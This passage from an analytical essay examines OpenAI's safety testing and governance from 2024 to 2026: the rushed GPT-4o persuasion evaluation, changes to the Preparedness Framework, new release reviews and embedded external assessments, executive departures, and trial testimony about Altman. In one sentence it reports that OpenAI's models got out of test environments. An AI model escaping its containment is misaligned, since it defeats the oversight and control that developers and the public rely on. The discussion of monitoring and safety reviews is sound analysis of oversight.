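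The three papers may well have relied on some of the same people, since few can have known how the final tests went. The Journal and Fortune both reported the nine days and the 20-hour shifts within a week, which could be because the details are true or because one person told both. Fortune's confirmation shows that other reporters found people willing to repeat the account, but not that those people were a second set of eyewitnesses. This hardly matters for the claim that testing was rushed, because the Preparedness representative confirmed the essentials. But the only independent support for the persuasion result is OpenAI's admission that some tests did come out higher.

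OpenAI also told Fortune that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely since May. This is decent evidence against an obvious disaster but poor evidence about the model's ability to persuade people. If a chatbot nudged large numbers of people towards a false belief, they might not notice, and nobody would report it to OpenAI as an accident.

### Persuasion leaves the framework

Complaints continued after GPT-4o. One of Fortune's sources said that Altman had pushed out o1, a reasoning model released in September 2024, to impress investors, and that he had overruled teams who thought it was not ready. Staff were still refining its answers after the launch, work that OpenAI normally finishes beforehand. Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, two of the directors who oversee safety, replied that the company had evaluated o1 rigorously. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI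 had cut the time it gave testers from months to days.

That same month OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), removing persuasion from the risks it must measure before a release. It now handles persuasion through its policies, by banning political campaigning with its products and watching for influence operations. It also dropped the low and medium ratings, which it said had played no operational part in its work. Because the current framework has no persuasion rating, a dispute like the one over GPT-4o's could not recur under it.

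OpenAI's reason was that persuasion does not meet its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. This is not very convincing by itself, because the 2023 definition of catastrophic risk was almost the same and OpenAI counted persuasion then. But the new version adds tests, such as requiring that the harm be immediate or impossible to repair, and persuasion fits those badly.

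In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported that experts disagreed about the change. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies dropping risks just as their models came close to posing them. Persuasion was the only category in which GPT-4o had scored above low. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked for anonymity, thought the change reasonable because persuasion is vague and hard to measure before release. The GPT-4o episode supports this view to some extent because, by OpenAI's own account, its staff ran a persuasion test and got the wrong answer.

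OpenAI's new release rules differ less from the old ones than they appear to. Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with precautions, where it had previously stopped at medium. But the old framework also let OpenAI release a model that rated high before safeguards, as long as the safeguards brought it down to medium. The new one requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves more to the company's judgement because it doesn't set a level the risk must be brought down to.

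OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if it publicly discloses the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more careful than the competitor. OpenAI launched GPT-4o one day before Google's conference, so critics had some reason to worry about a clause that refers to rivals.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that the framework only requests tests, because the chief executive can decide whether they happen. That is a fair reading, but the weakness predates the 2025 framework, since OpenAI's leadership already had the final say below the board when the company tested GPT-4o.

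OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it was releasing models more often than ever and needed tests that could keep up, so it would use automated tests for every launch and slower studies with human experts when needed. Shorter testing is therefore not always worse, but automated tests are a poor substitute for some studies. For example, OpenAI needed thousands of people and a second survey a week later to learn that the persuasive effect of GPT-4o's voice faded.

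### The release reviews of 2026

OpenAI now partly covers persuasion again, in a different document. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and covers "harmful manipulation". The Preparedness Framework still applies to the most serious risks. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, the company gave a model its first critical rating, for cybersecurity.

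OpenAI tightened its controls that year after its models got out of test environments. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documents should be required to continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI hopes these documents will one day be as rigorous as the aviation and nuclear industries' safety arguments, but calls that goal aspirational.

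In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release. A model now has to pass a review before it moves from one stage to the next. Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research and two other groups would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. In 2024, METR and Apollo had to wait until GPT-4o was public before they could examine it.

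On paper, these changes are improvements, and they address the complaint that OpenAI looked for some problems too late, but they do less about the complaint that it had already chosen the launch date. A Safety Advisory Group also reviewed GPT-4o, knowing in advance that it would have little time. The new reviews will work better only if the reviewers can postpone a launch, which is what the safety teams reportedly asked Murati for in May 2024.

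## What insiders said about the executives, and Murati's exit

Within weeks of GPT-4o's launch, Murati and other OpenAI executives tried to bring back Sutskever, whose departure was the most prominent of the spring. They worried that his and Leike's exits would set off a larger exodus, Seetharaman reported in September.

### The attempt to bring Sutskever back

Murati and Brockman told Sutskever that OpenAI was in disarray and could collapse if he stayed away. They also went to his home with cards and letters from employees who wanted him back. Altman visited too, and said he was sorry that others at the company had not worked something out. Sutskever told his former colleagues that he might well accept their offer to return. Soon afterwards, Brockman called and withdrew it.

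According to Seetharaman, the executives had trouble working out what Sutskever's job would be if he returned in 2024 and how he would get along with other researchers, including Pachocki, his successor as chief scientist. This was an old problem. Elon Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025, and *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* contains parts of his answers. He testified that in 2023 Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run".

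The journalist Karen Hao gives a similar account in *Empire of AI* (Hao, 2025), according to a detailed summary of the book. In her version, Sutskever was willing to consider returning if OpenAI seriously confronted its internal dysfunction, but leadership politics ended the effort within a day. Her account makes the withdrawal look worse for OpenAI because it suggests the company gave up a chance to deal with its problems as well as to rehire a scientist. The two accounts may not be independent, since Hao and Seetharaman may have talked to some of the same people.

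The court case only partly supports Seetharaman's account. According to WIRED, a lawyer for OpenAI said at the trial that Sutskever had been estranged from Altman and Brockman since the blip, despite attempts to repair the relationship. In his deposition, Sutskever guessed that he had last spoken to Brockman "maybe a year and a quarter ago". That would be around the middle of 2024, roughly when Brockman made the call in Seetharaman's account. Neither statement mentions the letters or the offer.

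Sutskever also said under oath that he had resigned because he had "a big new vision" and thought a new company would suit it better. This doesn't conflict with the story, since he could have had a vision for a new company and still been tempted by his old one, but it makes his resignation look less like a protest. On the other hand, he set up Safe Superintelligence to develop advanced AI without the distraction of releasing products, which OpenAI's longtime researchers had complained about.

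His deposition also provides a rare test of how well the Journal's reporters can describe someone who hasn't talked to them. A lawyer for OpenAI read him two sentences from a March 2025 article by Keach Hagey, Seetharaman's former colleague. He confirmed that he had been waiting for a board that would allow Altman's removal. But he denied having expected employees to cheer, and said he hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way. Seetharaman's account of the failed return depends less on guesses about what he expected, because it describes visits, letters and a phone call, which several people would remember.

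The warning that OpenAI might collapse is weaker evidence, because people begging someone to come back have good reason to exaggerate how much they need him.

### Schulman and Brockman

John Schulman was among those disappointed that Sutskever did not return. According to Seetharaman, he told colleagues this, complained of internal conflicts, and worried that OpenAI's original mission was becoming less important. He left for Anthropic in August.

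Schulman's public farewell was milder. He wrote that he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and that he was not leaving because OpenAI failed to support alignment research. Leike, who had moved to the same competitor three months earlier, had complained of the opposite. People are often more polite in public than with colleagues, so Schulman may have meant both his farewell and what he told colleagues. But his signed statement is a good reason not to assume he left for the same reasons as Leike. His exit left only three of OpenAI's 11 original co-founders at the company, by Fortune's (2024) count, and one of them, Brockman, was on leave.

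Brockman was president, but nobody reported to him. Current and former employees told Seetharaman that he got involved in any project he wanted and demanded last-minute changes to long-planned work. Murati and other executives then had to smooth things over. For years, staff had urged Altman to rein him in because they found his behaviour demoralising. In 2024 Altman and Brockman agreed that he should take a leave of absence. Brockman presented it on X as a holiday, his "first time to relax since co-founding OpenAI 9 years ago".

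Later accounts support the complaints, though several of them lead back to Murati:

- She told the board that Brockman went around her to Altman, according to TBPN's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a summary of an extract from Hagey's book *The Optimist*.
- Hao reports that Murati had discovered that Brockman once tried to push her out, during the development of GPT-4.
- Sutskever testified that he had sent the board a critical memo about Brockman, alongside a longer one about Altman.
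- In the longer memo he wrote that Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired.

The dispute with Amodei is the most useful of these for checking Seetharaman's phrase "for years", because Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020. Sutskever thought Amodei's conditions were unfair and blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them, so the dispute doesn't show that Brockman was at fault.

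Brockman returned from his leave, and the complaints did him little lasting harm. He has since gained "enormous power" inside the company as other senior leaders left, according to The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*.

### Murati leaves during a funding round

Seetharaman reported that Murati repeatedly delayed planned launches, including search and voice products, because she thought they weren't ready. She had apparently been worried about speed since at least September 2023, when, in Hao's account, she told Helen Toner over coffee that Altman was pushing the company to ship so fast that something bad could happen. So her refusal to postpone GPT-4o doesn't mean she didn't care about safety. She may have lost that argument with Altman, or thought this model was ready.

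When Murati announced her exit on 25 September 2024, she wrote that she wanted "to create the time and space to do my own exploration". Bob McGrew said he needed a break, and Barret Zoph said he wanted to explore new opportunities. Altman told staff that the three had decided to leave independently and amicably. None of the three publicly blamed safety concerns, Altman or the company's plans for their departure.

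At the time, OpenAI was seeking investment from Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, among others, in a $6.5 billion funding round. Its annualised revenue (recent income projected over a full year) had more than tripled in a year to about $4 billion, but the company was still losing billions. The day after Murati's announcement, the chief financial officer wrote to investors that the round should close by the following week. She also offered them calls with leaders of the product and research teams, for which the three people who had just resigned would have been obvious choices.

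OpenAI was also preparing to become a for-profit corporation. According to Hao, the plan would have kept the nonprofit but ended its direct control of the business. She argues that Altman and the investors wanted this because the board had used that control to fire him in 2023. A simpler explanation is that people who invest billions of dollars usually want ordinary shares and a board that has to consider their interests. The two motives are hard to tell apart, since the firing had also shown investors how easily they could lose their money.

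In October 2025, about a year before the investors' deadline, OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, according to The Information's *What the OpenAI Restructuring Means* (2025). State attorneys general had forced changes to the original plan, which Tyler Whitmer discussed with 80,000 Hours, and the nonprofit kept its governing role.

### What OpenAI said

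Altman was in Turin for Italian Tech Week when Murati resigned. He denied on stage that the departures had anything to do with the restructuring, and said he hoped for "a great transition for everyone involved".

Altman's denial may well be true. Seetharaman did not quote any of the departing executives saying they left over the new corporate structure. But some of OpenAI's longtime scientists told her that the money and the prospect of huge profits had corrupted the company's culture. Someone could leave for that reason without caring about the company's legal form, and Altman's denial doesn't cover that.

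OpenAI's spokeswoman rejected the article's general picture, saying that turning an unknown research lab into a global company within two years "requires growth and adaptation". She also disputed the claim that Altman was detached from daily business, saying he was very engaged in strategy and hiring and had driven the expansion of the product division.

This is compatible with most of what the insiders said. They complained that Altman was flying around the world promoting AI and raising money for chips and data centres, but a chief executive can do that while still setting strategy and hiring people. The complaint that he was detached is also hard to reconcile with the account of Fortune's sources, who said he overruled his own teams to get o1 released. In Hao's account, Altman privately promised Microsoft larger or faster deliveries than Murati had planned, and Murati and her colleagues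 had to deal with the consequences. Employees could easily have seen such a boss as both absent and meddling.

### Other reasons to leave

Seetharaman counted a little over 20 exits, only about 1% to 3% of a staff that more than doubled in under a year, and the full number of resignations was surely higher. The total is therefore not very informative, but the departure of so many of the people at the top within five months needs explaining. There are several possible reasons besides safety.

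Exhaustion as an explanation fits McGrew and Brockman best, since both said they wanted a rest. It is also consistent with the complaints about management, because constant conflict is tiring.

Better opportunities may explain why some executives left, but not why Murati and Brockman thought they had to tell Sutskever that OpenAI was in disarray. Sutskever's new company raised $1 billion, or $100 million per employee by Fortune's calculation, and Murati later founded a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. Few people get the chance to start a company on such terms, and those who do might leave even a well-run employer.

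Seetharaman reported that competitors had released models roughly as good as OpenAI's, while GPT-5 had run into setbacks and delays. This frustrated researchers who had joined because OpenAI was ahead. Their complaint is almost the opposite of Leike's, since people who want to regain a lead are unlikely to ask for slower launches.

Senior employees held valuable shares, so they could more easily afford to quit. That doesn't explain why they wanted to leave, and their colleagues who stayed were getting rich as well.

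Most of these people probably had more than one reason for leaving. Leike is the only one of the seven senior leaders Seetharaman named who publicly said he left because of OpenAI's approach to safety. Her article supports a broader explanation, in which conflicts over products, research and personalities made it unpleasant to work at the top of OpenAI. "Today I have made the difficult decision to stay at OpenAI," one technical employee joked in a post on the night Murati resigned.

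### What the executives said under oath

Much of the spring 2026 trial was about whether Altman tells the truth. Musk wanted $150 billion in damages, payable to OpenAI's nonprofit, and the removal of Altman and Brockman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), which Seetharaman helped report. OpenAI argued that Musk was trying to damage a competitor of his own AI company, xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Almost everyone who testified about the executives had something to gain or lose. The share values below come from Reuters and WIRED.

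| Person | Interest in the case |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Sued OpenAI and owns a competitor |
| Sam Altman | Could lose his job |
| Greg Brockman | Could lose his job, and owns about $30 billion of OpenAI shares |
| Ilya Sutskever | Owns about $7 billion of OpenAI shares, but runs a competitor |
| Mira Murati | Runs a competitor |
| Helen Toner | Voted to fire Altman, and had that decision to defend |

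Murati said in recorded video testimony that she was worried about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also said that Altman was "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her and others. Bloomberg Government reported that she accused Musk of "creating chaos", but that looks like a slip, because the concern she described was about Altman.

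Her testimony is a named, firsthand account of the "chaos and infighting among executives" that Seetharaman described, though it mostly concerns 2023 and earlier. It can explain why relations at the top were already bad when 2024 began, but not why Murati stayed for ten months after the blip and then resigned.

Murati also criticised the board's decision to fire Altman and said that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", The Verge (2026) reported. Yet she had done a lot to bring that decision about. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". After the firing, she and other executives told the board that the executive team would quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's reporting. Murati may have distrusted Altman and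 still thought that the board's way of removing him would destroy the company. Her criticism of the board helped OpenAI, which makes it harder to dismiss her testimony as an attack by a competitor.

Sutskever's evidence is more damaging at first sight. The first page of his 52-page memo to the independent directors accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever thought the right response was to fire Altman. He kept the memo from Altman because he expected him to find a way to make the discussions with the directors "disappear". Billions of dollars of Sutskever's wealth depend on OpenAI's success, so he had little financial reason to make its chief executive look bad. He also believed OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

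But the memo and Murati's testimony are partly the same evidence. Sutskever said that most or all of his screenshots came from her, and he took her word for what had happened to other people without checking with them. For example, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether a company lawyer thought that GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, had to go before a safety board. Under questioning, Sutskever admitted that he didn't know whether the model had gone before the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati did have firsthand knowledge of her conversation with Altman and, according to The Verge, testified that what he told her was untrue.

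Sutskever's testimony about the dispute over Pachocki is different because he was describing what Altman had told him. It is the best confirmation of the Journal's December 2023 report, based on unnamed sources, that Altman promised the same responsibilities to two people at once.

Reuters reported that Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman, but he described a less organised effort in his deposition. He said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but wouldn't call it "planning" because removal hadn't seemed feasible. He said he put the memo together after the independent directors asked him for screenshots. He also thought the board had rushed the firing because its members were inexperienced.

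Toner testified that there had been "no one single cause" for the firing, Fortune (2026) reported. She described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. Her testimony matches what she told the Journal in 2023, before anyone had sued.

"I was not trying to deceive the board," Altman said, blaming "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman said he believed he was honest and trustworthy. Asked again, he said, "I do not think so," DW reported. These answers are mainly about his intentions. Murati and Sutskever complained that he told different people different things, which he could have done while believing he was only being agreeable.

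Bret Taylor, the chair of the board, testified that Altman had been "forthright with me and the other board members". But Taylor joined the board only when Altman returned in November 2023, so he could not say from his own experience how Altman had treated the directors who fired him.
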